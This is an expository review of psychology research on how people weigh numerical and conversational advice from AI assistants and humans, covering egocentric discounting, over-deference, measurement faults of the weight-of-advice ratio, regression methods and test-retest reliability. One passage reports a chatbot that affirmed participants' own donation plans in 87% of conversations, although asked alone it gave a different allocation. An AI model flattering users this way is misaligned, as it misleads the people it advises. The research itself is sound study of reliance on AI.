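The students gave little weight to the advice closest to their own estimates. The weight rose steeply as the gap between advice and estimate grew, then declined slowly, although the number of kilometres by which they changed their estimates kept growing. When the advice was closest, they left their estimates unchanged about 80% of the time but became more confident in them. This gain in confidence shrank as the gap grew and disappeared once the advice was 35% to 40% away. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in various foods,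 produced much the same pattern.

Suppose the user who expects a job to take 40 hours gets an estimate of 42 from the assistant and stays at 40. Her weight of advice is 0, the same as if she had ignored the assistant, but she may now be surer of her figure and stop checking it. If both estimates leave out the same task, her extra confidence is unfounded. Weight of advice can't detect this influence because it measures only how far her estimate moves.

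Yaniv and Milyavsky showed people two, four or eight other opinions at once and found that they tended to ignore the ones furthest from their own. Ignoring outliers can improve accuracy, but only if those opinions are far from the group's consensus, rather than just far from the person's own opinion.

### Decline, compromise or adopt

Few people go about two fifths of the way towards every piece of advice, although a mean weight of 0.39 suggests this. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) plots the weights from three sets of experiments, and the plots have peaks at 0, at 1 and somewhere between. People often either keep their own estimate or adopt the advice in full, and at other times they blend the two.

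Himmelstein's model splits the response into two stages. In the first, the person declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. In the second, which applies only to compromises, the person settles on a weight between 0 and 1. The average weight is then

average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × μ

where μ is the average weight among the compromises. Declining contributes nothing to the sum because its weight is 0. The model describes the compromises with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for proportions, which has one parameter for their average and another for how tightly they cluster around it. Researchers can then let something like the distance of the advice affect each stage separately.

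Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to Schultze and colleagues' data. They traced the low weight students gave to advice near their own estimates to the first stage, where students declined the advice. They traced the more general tendency to favour one's own estimate to the second stage, where students who compromised stayed closer to their own figure. The same low average weight can therefore result from refusing advice often or from moving only slightly towards it.

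In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted this kind of model to over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. People most often compromised between their own judgment and the advice, and fairly rarely adopted the advice outright. But responses varied widely across both studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

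Outright adoption is the response to watch for when checking for over-deference, because the user takes on all of the assistant's error. But adoption alone doesn't show that a user defers too much. A user who adopts the figure of 60 hours may have judged that the assistant knows far more about such jobs, or may not have thought about it at all.

### Estimates labelled as AI advice

In a series of experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This held for estimates about a picture and for forecasts of songs' popularity and of whether people would find each other attractive. Psychologists had long expected the opposite, that people would be wary of advice from machines. Dietvorst and colleagues named this wariness "algorithm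 aversion" in 2015.

The effect weakened in two situations that matter for assistants: when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's, and when they had forecasting experience. Logg and colleagues report that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result, so the people best placed to judge the advice under-used it.

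Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis found that lay people and experts were both more likely to adopt an algorithm's figure outright than a person's. When they compromised between their own figure and the advice, the source made little difference. What Logg and colleagues called appreciation was therefore mainly a greater readiness to adopt the algorithm's answer outright, which the averages don't show.

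Later work has partly confirmed the result. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues ran two large experiments in which they tried to produce algorithm aversion by showing participants that the algorithm was good but imperfect, which is when aversion should appear. Aversion did not appear, and participants discounted identical advice less if they believed that an algorithm had produced at least part of it.

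By contrast, a meta-analysis reported in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it, although they rate AI-written advice just as highly when they are only judging it. The preference for human advice is weaker when the decision feels remote from the person's own life. This may explain much of the disagreement between the studies, because guessing a song's chart position is far removed from most people's lives, while the association's example is deciding whether to adopt a health plan.

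#### A forecasting game with weights for AI and human advice

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured the weight of advice for different sources in a game where 69 participants played city managers. In each round, participants read about a municipal problem and made a forecast, such as how many businesses would apply for a grant. They then saw advice and forecast again. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Liu and Sinchaisri had fixed all the numbers in advance, so no live AI system was involved.

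Participants gave an average weight of 0.38 to the enterprise AI, 0.41 to the personal AI and 0.44 to the human expert. These figures are close to Bailey and colleagues' mean for human advisers, and the differences among the three could easily be due to chance. Each source also came with its own set of forecasting problems, in the same order for everyone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the label.

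Liu and Sinchaisri also fitted a single weight to each source's pooled rounds, which gave much higher figures of 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for each of the others. Pooling counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap between the first forecast and the advice, so rounds with large disagreements affect the result most. The higher figures mean that participants moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their own view, contrary to Yaniv's early finding. The pooled calculation shows participants giving the AI's advice more weight than their own forecasts, while the other calculation shows them discounting it.

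There is some evidence that participants should have moved further toward the advice. In a later part of the game, they saw forecasts from both AI sources. In the rounds where Liu and Sinchaisri had not adjusted the advice, participants' final forecasts were off by 30.3 on average, while the simple average of the two AI forecasts would have been off by 25.0.

The game also included rounds in which participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. When the code had four characters, they obtained the advice in 51% of rounds. When it had ten characters and they had eight seconds to type it, they obtained the advice in 20%, partly because many who tried ran out of time. Real users of an assistant decide every time whether to ask for advice, and experiments that display it automatically leave out that decision.

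#### When the AI contradicts a firm belief

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants then saw either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" from an "AI Assistant" and could revise their answer. Each participant judged 160 photographs, which produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

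On average, participants moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They hardly moved when it confirmed a strong belief, and they moved furthest when it contradicted one. Under Bayes' rule, they should move less when the AI contradicts a strong belief than when they are unsure. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and it answers "Over 21". Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that this answer was correct should move to 80%, a shift of 30 points. Someone who started at 5% should move only to about 17%, a shift of 12 points, because a person with good reason to be nearly certain should suspect that the AI is wrong.

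Participants could therefore have been deferring too much on the questions where they felt surest. Their behaviour could also be reasonable, because people who report 5% may not be that sure, and being contradicted may remind them of their doubt. Kovach and colleagues also point out that there is no single correct response when people don't know how the AI produces its recommendations. But the pattern was the same among participants who had received details of the AI's accuracy.

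Experts again seem to behave differently. Kovach and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave AI advice about X-rays too little weight relative to their own opinion. This study and Logg and colleagues' findings on forecasters suggest that professionals risk under-using advice, and that an assistant should not assume that everyone who uses it at work relies on it too much.

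### Advice in conversation

Advice shown as a number on a screen lacks most of what makes a chatbot persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and counted how often the participant ended up agreeing.

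One of their four experiments tested how much the conversation itself mattered. For the last question, the researchers picked one that the student had answered correctly and with high confidence, 95% on average. The AI then argued for the wrong answer and persuaded the student in 42% of conversations. When students saw only a one-line message stating that the wrong answer was correct, 17% switched. This fits the idea that people discount advice when they can't see the reasons for it, although a chatbot can also flatter, insist and respond to objections, which might explain some of the difference.

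#### Learning whether the assistant is reliable

The students learned from the assistant's record only if they were shown the right answers. Among those who had received feedback after each conversation, 67% switched to the wrong answer if the assistant had been right on the previous four questions, and 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, a difference small enough to be chance.

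In an earlier experiment without feedback, the final question was the one each student felt least sure about. On that question, students hardly discounted the assistant's advice, agreeing with it about 90% of the time whether its record was perfect, mixed or entirely wrong.

Many of these students relied on the assistant too much, judging by the outcome, but the evidence that their strategy was faulty is weaker. The researchers had chosen questions that people find hard, and students in the no-feedback experiment got only 49% right on their own, no better than guessing. Their confidence was also a poor guide, since each student had answered some questions confidently but wrongly. A student who knew this about herself, and knew that chatbots usually do well on such questions, would have good reason to defer. She had no way of knowing that this chatbot had been instructed to argue for a wrong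 answer.

#### Chatbots compared with human advisers

Jones and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with human advisers recruited online. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser defended the answer the participant already had. When the adviser disagreed with the participant in the first conversation, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 50%.

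The participants didn't know in advance which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly afterwards. Being told that the adviser was an AI therefore can't explain the AI's advantage, but a general belief that chatbots are knowledgeable may have contributed to it. The comparison also favoured the AI because the human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and in nearly half of their conversations they had to argue against their own answer.

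A good record increased agreement with the AI much more than agreement with human advisers. Participants agreed with the AI on the final question 90% of the time if it had argued for the right answer in all four earlier conversations, and 55% of the time if it had done so in only half of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. The final answer was as likely to be wrong as right, so participants who had learned to trust the AI also risked accepting a wrong answer.

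#### When the user has no answer of her own

People who ask a chatbot a question often haven't already made their own estimate, unlike participants in a judge-advisor experiment. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied a situation closer to this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could answer "I don't know". Some could consult an AI, which the researchers had chosen because it nearly always got these details wrong.

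In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time with it. In a later experiment with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. The drop in "I don't know" answers was just as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

Paying people for right answers and penalizing them for wrong ones made them more careful. With these incentives, people who had access to the AI consulted it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without them, and were right 17% of the time rather than 10%. People without the AI were right 33% of the time under the same incentives.

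As in Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants couldn't know how bad the advice was, so their mistakes don't prove that their strategy was faulty. But they did better with incentives, which suggests that some of the earlier deference came from not bothering to think. The experiment also shows a gap in the evidence for egocentric discounting. People may keep to an estimate partly because they have already made it, and a user who asks the AI before thinking about the question has not yet made one.

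*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports a randomised comparison in which advice from generative AI increased people's confidence both in themselves and in the AI. The rise in confidence may therefore not depend on the advice being bad. A user who sounds sure of an answer may have become sure only after reading the assistant's answer.

#### Preferring AI advice without acting on it

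Conversation doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 included the people who acted as advisers.

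Participants rated the AI as far more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, but there was only weak evidence that the AI had no effect compared with no advice.

The content of the advice helps explain this result. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90, so following either would have led to a similar donation. The AI also largely adapted to the user in conversation. It affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the same model was asked outside a conversation how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

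People have little reason to change a decision when an adviser agrees with them, so an unchanged decision is poor evidence that they resisted the adviser's influence. A large change would not have shown over-deference here either, because there is no correct amount to give.

### Over-deference behind a low average

The evidence suggests that egocentric discounting also occurs with numerical advice from AI when people have already committed to an estimate. Liu and Sinchaisri's average weights for AI sources fall in the same range as those for people, although their pooled figures are above one half. Discounting is much less evident in conversations about hard questions. However, Jones and colleagues and Marcoccia and colleagues counted choices, so their percentages can't be converted into weights. The experiments on weight of advice described here also didn't use free conversation with a language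 model.

Some users may be deferring too much even where the average weight is well below one half. The table shows three invented groups, each with an average weight of about 0.39. In all three, the user's typical error on a job is 10 hours and the assistant's is 15, the two errors are independent, and users cannot tell on which jobs the assistant is right, so the optimal weight is 0.31.

| Group | Decline | Compromise | Adopt | Error variance |
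|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone compromises | 0% | 100%, at a weight of 0.39 | 0% | 71 |
| Mixed responses | 35% | 55%, at an average weight of 0.53 | 10% | 104 |
| Everyone picks one estimate | 61% | 0% | 39% | 149 |

For simplicity, the calculation gives every compromise in the mixed group the same weight. The best possible error variance is 69, and users who never asked the assistant would have 100. The first group almost reaches the best possible result. Users in the last group adopt the assistant's larger errors in full on 39% of jobs and get no benefit from its advice on the rest, so they would be better off without the assistant.

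The average can also hide differences between questions. Suppose a user always gives the assistant's estimates a weight of 0.39. On software jobs, which she knows well, her typical error is 10 hours and the assistant's is 20, so the optimal weight is 0.2. On building work, the figures are reversed and the optimal weight is 0.8. She therefore defers too much on software and too little on building work. Her typical error on software is 9.9 hours with advice, compared with 10 alone and 8.9 at the optimal weight. Telling her to rely less on the assistant would improve her software estimates but make her building estimates worse.

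## Whether weight of advice measures what it should

Researchers calculated most of the average weights in those experiments by dividing how far a person moved their estimate by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. This division causes problems, mostly when the gap is small, but researchers have found ways around most of them. Interpreting a high weight is harder, because people can move towards advice for reasons that have little to do with the adviser.

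### Faults of the ratio

If the user expects a job to take 40 hours and the assistant also says 40, the gap between their estimates is zero and the weight of advice is undefined, whatever she does next. Researchers have to drop such cases, so the remaining weights describe only how she behaves when the two estimates differ. This matters because a competent user and a competent assistant will often agree, especially on easy jobs.

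When the gap is small but not zero, the ratio swings wildly. A user's second answer can drift by an hour or two for no reason connected with the advice. If the assistant says 60 and she drifts from 40 to 42, her weight of advice is 0.1. If the assistant says 41 and she drifts by the same two hours, it is 2, and a drift to 38 gives −2. Suppose that she really gives the advice a weight of w and that her final estimate also contains some drift, e. Then

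measured weight = w + e / (advice − initial estimate)

so the same drift does twenty times as much damage with a gap of one hour as with a gap of twenty. Rounding has a similar effect. A user who thinks in steps of five hours, hears 43 and wants to go halfway must choose between staying at 40, which scores 0, and moving to 45, which scores 1.67.

Researchers usually respond by discarding or altering the awkward scores. Liu and Sinchaisri, for example, left out rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first forecast. They then set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, as Schultze and colleagues did in their experiments on the distance of advice. Truncation removes the values outside this range but biases the average towards the middle of the scale.

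For example, a user might ignore the assistant completely but give second answers that drift. She first estimates 40 hours for each of five jobs, is advised 44 each time, and gives final estimates of 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44. Her weights are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which correctly average 0. Truncation changes the two negative weights to 0 and raises the average to 0.3, about the figure that earlier authors considered typical. Deleting the negative weights would be worse, raising the average to 0.5. The table repeats the truncated calculation for other users with the same drift.

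| Weight the user really gives | Average after truncation, advice 20 hours away | Average after truncation, advice 4 hours away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

When the advice is close to the user's first estimate, a user who ignores the assistant and one who adopts everything it suggests look much more alike than they are. The bias is probably smaller in real experiments, because many people keep their first number or copy the advice exactly, which leaves no drift to truncate. Schultze and colleagues report that less than 5% of weights fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

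The ratio also misses the confidence people can gain from advice close to their own estimate. The fitted curves for Schultze and colleagues' students show a gain of roughly one point on a seven-point scale when the advice was 5% away. If the assistant says exactly 40, matching the user's first estimate, the advice should reassure her most, but she has no score. The only way to detect this influence is to ask how sure she is before and after she sees the advice.

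### Estimating the weight by regression

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, argue that ratios create measurement problems and tie researchers to one experimental procedure. They propose estimating the weight from many judgments at once. For person i and question j, with initial estimate I, advice A and final estimate F, the model is

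F_ij = (1 − w_ij) I_ij + w_ij A_ij + ε_ij

w_ij = β₀ + α_i + α_j

The first line describes the final estimate as a weighted average of the initial estimate and the advice, plus an error ε for drift. In the second line, the weight is made up of an overall average β₀, an adjustment α_i for the person and an adjustment α_j for the question. The adjustments are assumed to follow normal distributions centred on zero, and fitting the model estimates how much the weight varies across people and questions. Researchers can add terms to the second line to test whether, for example, an adviser's expertise changes the weight.

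Nothing in this model requires dividing by the gap. For a single user and no adjustments, the regression weight is

w = sum of (gap × movement) / sum of (gap²)

where the gap is the advice minus the initial estimate, and the movement is the final estimate minus the initial one. Suppose a user goes from 40 to 42 after hearing 41, and on another job from 40 to 50 after hearing 60. Her two ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, or 0.75 after truncation. The regression gives (1 × 2 + 20 × 10) / (1 + 400), or 0.50, because the near advice hardly counts. A job on which she and the assistant agree adds nothing to either sum, so it no longer breaks the calculation, though it still gives no information about her weight.

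The drawback is that large gaps between the user's initial estimate and the advice have the most influence on the result. If a user treats near and distant advice differently, a single weight mostly describes her response to distant advice, unless the model includes a term for distance. Like an average of ratios, a single weight also combines the cases where she declines the advice, compromises with it or adopts it.

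#### What the reanalysis found

Rebholz and colleagues reanalysed data from several kinds of experiment. In Logg and colleagues' data, they again found that lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. Experts gave all advice less weight than lay people did and made no distinction between the two sources, so they seem to have been reluctant to take advice from anyone, not just the algorithm.

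They also studied people who received several pieces of advice at once and found no evidence that some pieces carried more weight than others. A ratio is hard to use here because the user moves towards several numbers at once, but a regression can estimate a weight for each. Liu and Sinchaisri fitted a simpler model, without adjustments for people or questions, to rounds in which participants saw forecasts from two AI systems. The weights were 0.35 for the participants' own first forecasts, 0.37 for the enterprise AI's and 0.28 for the personal AI's.

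In another set of experiments, people took turns editing an answer that the previous person had left. Rebholz and colleagues found no evidence that the earlier answer's influence changed along the chain. These people had never given an estimate of their own, so the model related each new answer to the one before it. An assistant could make the same comparison in ordinary chat, where it rarely learns what the user thought at first, but the result would not measure deference. A user who writes 58 into her plan after the assistant suggests 60 may have moved from 40, or may have expected 58 all along.

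#### What one conversation lacks

The regression needs many judgments, preferably from many people answering the same questions. In one conversation, the assistant might see a single user go from 40 to 55 after hearing 60. The model then says that

15 = 20w + ε

If a user's estimate moves 15 hours toward advice that was 20 hours away, the move fits a weight of 0.75 with no drift, a weight of 0.5 with five hours of drift, or a weight of 0 with fifteen hours of drift. The assistant also can't tell whether an unusual weight is typical of this user or specific to this question.

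Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024), in *Time for an Update*, give figures for how informative one answer is. They showed 297 people twenty invented findings from psychology, such as that hungry people are more cooperative than people who have eaten. Participants rated how likely each finding was to be true, saw how many studies, out of a set of four to twelve, had supported it, and rated it again. A regression measured how far they moved from their first rating towards the share of studies that found the effect.

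The weights varied much more between people (standard deviation 0.24) than between questions (0.05). The drift in a single answer had a standard deviation of 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the evidence is always 0.3 away from a person's first rating, this drift adds noise of about 0.52 to each measured weight, more than twice the real spread between people.

A model of this kind deals with the noise by starting from the group average and moving only part of the way towards a person's own score. Ignoring the small differences between questions, the share of the way is

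τ² / (τ² + σ² / (n × gap²))

where τ is the spread between people, σ is the drift and n is the number of answers. With these figures, the model should move 18% of the way after one answer, about half after five and 81% after twenty. If the group average is 0.6 and a person scores 0.9, the best estimate of that person's weight is 0.65 after one answer and 0.84 after twenty. An assistant that took a single score at face value would greatly overestimate how unusual its users are. The exact numbers would differ for AI advice, because these people were responding to study results.

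The weight also depended on how participants rated their own expertise. Those at the top of the scale gave the studies a weight about 0.31 lower than those at the bottom, other things being equal. None of the participants had studied psychology, and Schreiner and colleagues had chosen hypotheses they believed nobody had tested, so most of this sense of expertise was probably unfounded. A low weight can therefore reflect misplaced confidence as well as knowledge.

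### What a high weight means

Even with enough data to establish that a user's weight of advice is 0.75, an assistant can't infer from that figure why she moved towards the advice. Part of the movement may come from anchoring, a pull towards a number a person has just seen. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, in *Assimilation to External Cues*, treat anchoring and advice-taking as related phenomena because both random numbers and other people's estimates can influence a person's estimate of, for example, the height of a tower.

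In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) ran four experiments in which they presented advice to participants as useless. Participants still moved their estimates towards it, and this movement remained after the researchers controlled for any deliberate use of the advice. They also found that the anchoring effect was the same whatever the quality of the advice.

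The optimal weight for useless advice is 0, so these participants were over-deferring even if their weights were low by the usual standard. Anchoring may also help explain why people in the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled gave a weight of 0.32 to advisers described as poor. Warning a user that the assistant is often wrong can correct a mistaken belief about its accuracy, but that may not be enough, because the participants in these experiments were influenced by advice they already knew was useless.

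#### Second thoughts

A user may also change her estimate because she has thought again. Suppose her first estimate is 40, but while the assistant is replying she remembers that the job includes testing, and she would now say 50 if asked. She then hears 60 and settles on 55. Measured from 50, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5, which is right if she and the assistant are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The formula measures from 40 and gives 0.75, so she seems to be deferring too much.

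Second thoughts bias the weight of advice because they often move a user's estimate in the same direction as the advice. For example, if a user left a task out of her first estimate, thinking longer will tend to raise it, and a good assistant's estimate will also be higher than her first one. Random second thoughts would only add noise, provided that researchers didn't truncate the weights.

The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. In the first part of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, the average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 between the first and final forecasts. They note that the study had no condition in which people forecast twice without advice, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Advice probably accounts for most of it, since participants learned nothing else between the two forecasts, but this is a guess.

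#### The comparison that would separate them

An experimenter can separate these effects by varying what people see between their two estimates. In the invented experiment below, the first estimates in each of three large groups average 40 hours.

| What the group sees before answering again | Average final estimate | Share of the distance from 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 hours | 0.15 |
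| The number 60, described as random | 46 hours | 0.30 |
| 60, described as the assistant's estimate | 55 hours | 0.75 |

Second thoughts account for 0.15 of the movement and anchoring for another 0.15. The remaining 0.45 comes from people's belief that the source of the number is worth listening to. Without the first two groups, a researcher would attribute the whole 0.75 to the advice, and perhaps to trust in the assistant.

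Once an assistant has given a user its estimate, it can't find out what she would have said without that advice. A company could withhold advice from a random selection of users to measure how far people change their minds without it on average, but a particular user might change her mind much more or less than that.

#### Users who choose when to ask

Weight of advice also doesn't measure how often a user asks for advice. In the ten rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's game that required a code to see the personal AI's advice, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained it, and three obtained it every time. Suppose one user asks about every job and gives the advice a weight of 0.4, while another asks about one job in ten and gives it a weight of 0.9. The second user looks far more deferential by this measure, but the advice has an average weight of only 0.09 in her estimates across all jobs. If she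 asks only about jobs she knows nothing about, 0.9 may be the right weight for those jobs.

### How measuring changes behaviour

Calculating weight of advice requires asking the user for an estimate before showing the advice, as most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed do. Guo and colleagues assume that people make their own prediction, partly to rule out participants who anchor on the AI and never consider their own view. Many users of a real assistant may anchor on it in this way.

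Asking for an estimate first may change how people use the advice that follows. *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015) reports five studies comparing people who gave their own estimate before seeing advice with people who saw the advice before forming an opinion. Those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their answers ended up close to it. These results suggest that when an assistant asks for a user's view first to measure how close their answers are to its advice, the question itself could bring those answers closer.

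Yet when Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details in films, people who could consult an AI before answering relied heavily on its wrong answers. The questions may explain the difference, since someone who remembers nothing about a uniform's colour has no view of her own to adjust the AI's answer towards. Either way, we can't assume that weights measured after an initial estimate apply to users who ask the assistant first. Finding out how asking first affects over-deference would require trials designed to test it.

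People may also put less effort into an estimate they know they can revise. In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, the first forecast counted for 25% of the score in each round and the final one for 75%. A player who saves her effort for the final forecast will make a rough first one and then revise it a lot, partly because she has only just started to think, so her high weight of advice would reflect the scoring rule.

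#### Expecting advice

Participants in a judge-advisor experiment normally know that advice is coming. Psychologists at the University of Tübingen tested whether this expectation inflates the weight participants give the advice, in five experiments with 2,019 people in total. The researchers reasoned that people who expect help might treat their first estimates as provisional, while people who think they have finished might defend their answers.

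In the first two experiments, participants estimated the carbon footprints of sixteen products. Some knew from the start that they would receive advice and a chance to revise, while others learned this only after giving all their first estimates. Both groups gave the advice nearly the same weight. In the next two experiments, the researchers told participants for each question that the chance of receiving advice was either 80% or 20%. People gave advice slightly more weight when the chance was 80%, by 0.046 for carbon footprints and 0.023 for the number of objects in a photograph. In the last and largest experiment, each person had the same probability, either 80% or 20%, for every question, and the effect disappeared.

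*Advanced Statistical Modeling of Ecological Constraints in Information Sampling and Utilization* (2023), a dissertation from the same university, confirms the question-by-question effect with regression weights. The effect seems to be real but too small to worry about. Expecting advice did not change how much people's accuracy improved in any of the five experiments, and a difference of 0.05 is small compared with the variation between experiments. People who open a chat with an assistant already expect advice, so the laboratory resembles ordinary use in this respect.

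A more worrying result from the first experiment is that asking participants about their feelings may have changed how much weight they gave to advice. About half of them filled in a short questionnaire about their current feelings between their first and final estimates. Among those who hadn't expected advice, the questionnaire raised the weight of advice by 0.13, several times the effect that the experiments were designed to find. It had no clear effect on those who had expected advice. The researchers suggest that reflecting on their feelings made people less defensive about their first answers. They noticed the effect only afterwards and dropped the questionnaire from later experiments, so it may be a fluke. If it is real, an assistant that asks how sure the user is, to detect the reassurance that the ratio misses, might also change the weight of advice, because its question would come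 at much the same point.

#### First estimates that already contain advice

Repeated use creates a different problem, because if a user learns from the assistant's answers, her later first estimates are no longer independent of it. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) describes learning as a neglected advantage of taking advice. Suppose the assistant keeps adding time for testing, and after a month the user does so herself. She now starts at 55, hears 60 and stays at 55. Her weight of advice has fallen from 0.75 to 0, although the assistant has influenced her estimate as much as before.

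Her weight of advice falls by the same amount whether the assistant was right or wrong about testing. The fall is good news if the assistant was right, but if it was wrong, she has absorbed its error and would now repeat it without asking.

### What better statistics can repair

A regression on a few dozen of one user's numerical estimates, recorded before and after advice, would correct most of the arithmetic faults in weight of advice. It can include advice close to the user's first estimate without letting it dominate, and it makes truncation unnecessary. When the user has answered only a few questions, data from other users would help the regression allow for noise. Measuring the user's confidence requires an extra question, which might change the user's behaviour.

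More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal why the user changes her estimate. Suppose her second thoughts regularly take her halfway to the assistant's figure before she sees it, and she then gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Her measured weight will be 0.75 whether the assistant observes ten jobs or a thousand, and the extra jobs will only make the assistant more certain of the wrong number.

The assistant could get a rough comparison by asking the user to reconsider her estimate before it shows its own. If she says 40, changes it to 46 on reflection, and settles on 55 after seeing the assistant's 60, she has given the advice a weight of 9/14, or 0.64, measured from 46. This excludes any rethinking she did before seeing the advice, but it doesn't remove the effect of anchoring, and being asked to reconsider may change how she treats the advice. In most conversations, the assistant is unlikely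 to get even an initial estimate.

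## Differences between users and how stable they are

A weight of advice calculated from many answers may still reflect only how the user behaved on the day she gave them. Someone who adopts every figure the assistant suggests may always do so, or she may be tired, rushed or new to the subject. An assistant that remembers its users could apply its judgment of her to the next conversation only if the tendency lasts.

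### The same people two weeks later

In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) gave 39 healthy adults the same advice-taking test twice, two weeks apart. On each of 153 trials, participants predicted which of two colours would win a lottery. A pie chart showed the true odds, and a video showed an adviser holding up one of the colours. The adviser knew more than the chart showed, but participants knew he might have a reason to mislead them. His advice was consistently helpful at first, and then his intentions began to change rapidly.

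The researchers measured test-retest reliability, or how closely a person's two scores matched, with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

An ICC of 1 means that each person got the same score both times, and an ICC of 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second. Karvelis and colleagues use the convention that values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

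Most measures had an ICC below 0.5, including how often people followed the advice and how much weight they gave it relative to the pie chart. The researchers estimated that weight by fitting a model of learning. The exceptions were accuracy (0.61), the tendency to keep a strategy after a win (0.52) and the randomness of people's choices (0.56). These figures are rough because, with 39 people, a measured ICC of 0.5 is consistent with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7.

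Suppose an assistant flags the 20% of its users who follow its advice most, and that measure has a reliability of 0.5. If scores are normally distributed, about 44% of the flagged users would be in the top 20% again two weeks later, compared with 20% if users were flagged at random. The flag would therefore be better than chance, but out of date for most flagged users.

#### Noise or change

Low reliability can mean that people change or that the test measures them badly. To separate the two, Karvelis and colleagues simulated 39 participants, each with the parameters estimated for a real participant, and then tried to recover those parameters from the simulated choices. Simulated participants don't change, so any mismatch between the original and recovered parameters is measurement noise.

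In the simulation, the recovered values for three of the model's seven parameters agreed with the true ones only at about 0.5, so noise alone would have made them unreliable. For the weight people gave to advice, agreement was above 0.7 in the simulation but below 0.5 between the real sessions. The gap was wider for one of the learning rates, which the researchers could recover almost perfectly (0.96). Much of the instability in these two parameters therefore seems to come from people behaving differently on the two days.

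Practice explains little of the unreliability. In the second session, people expected the adviser to be more helpful and followed him more, without becoming more accurate, but this shift lowered reliability by only 0.02 or 0.03. Karvelis and colleagues suspect that passing states such as mood, motivation and energy contributed, but they didn't measure them. Some participants may also have tried a new strategy. The simulation also understates the noise, because no model matches people exactly.

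The test also differs from ordinary use of an assistant. It is meant to show how people judge another person's changing intentions, and researchers have used versions of it to study schizophrenia and autism. Participants had reason to suspect deceit and learned the outcome of every trial. People who use an assistant at work probably worry more about its competence than its motives, and they may not find out for months whether its advice was right. Their habits could be steadier than the behaviour of someone judging whether a stranger is lying. Reliability also depends on how much people differ from each other, because a task on which everyone behaves alike has a low ICC even if each person is fairly consistent.

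### Consistency within one session

People's use of advice is fairly consistent across tasks done on the same day. In *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others* (Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich, 2017), students estimated the distances between European capitals and the body weights of people in photographs, with advice on both. Students who gave advice more weight on one task tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.49 among 251 students and 0.56 among another 351. Each student's average came from only 20 estimates per task, so the correlation between their underlying tendencies is probably higher.

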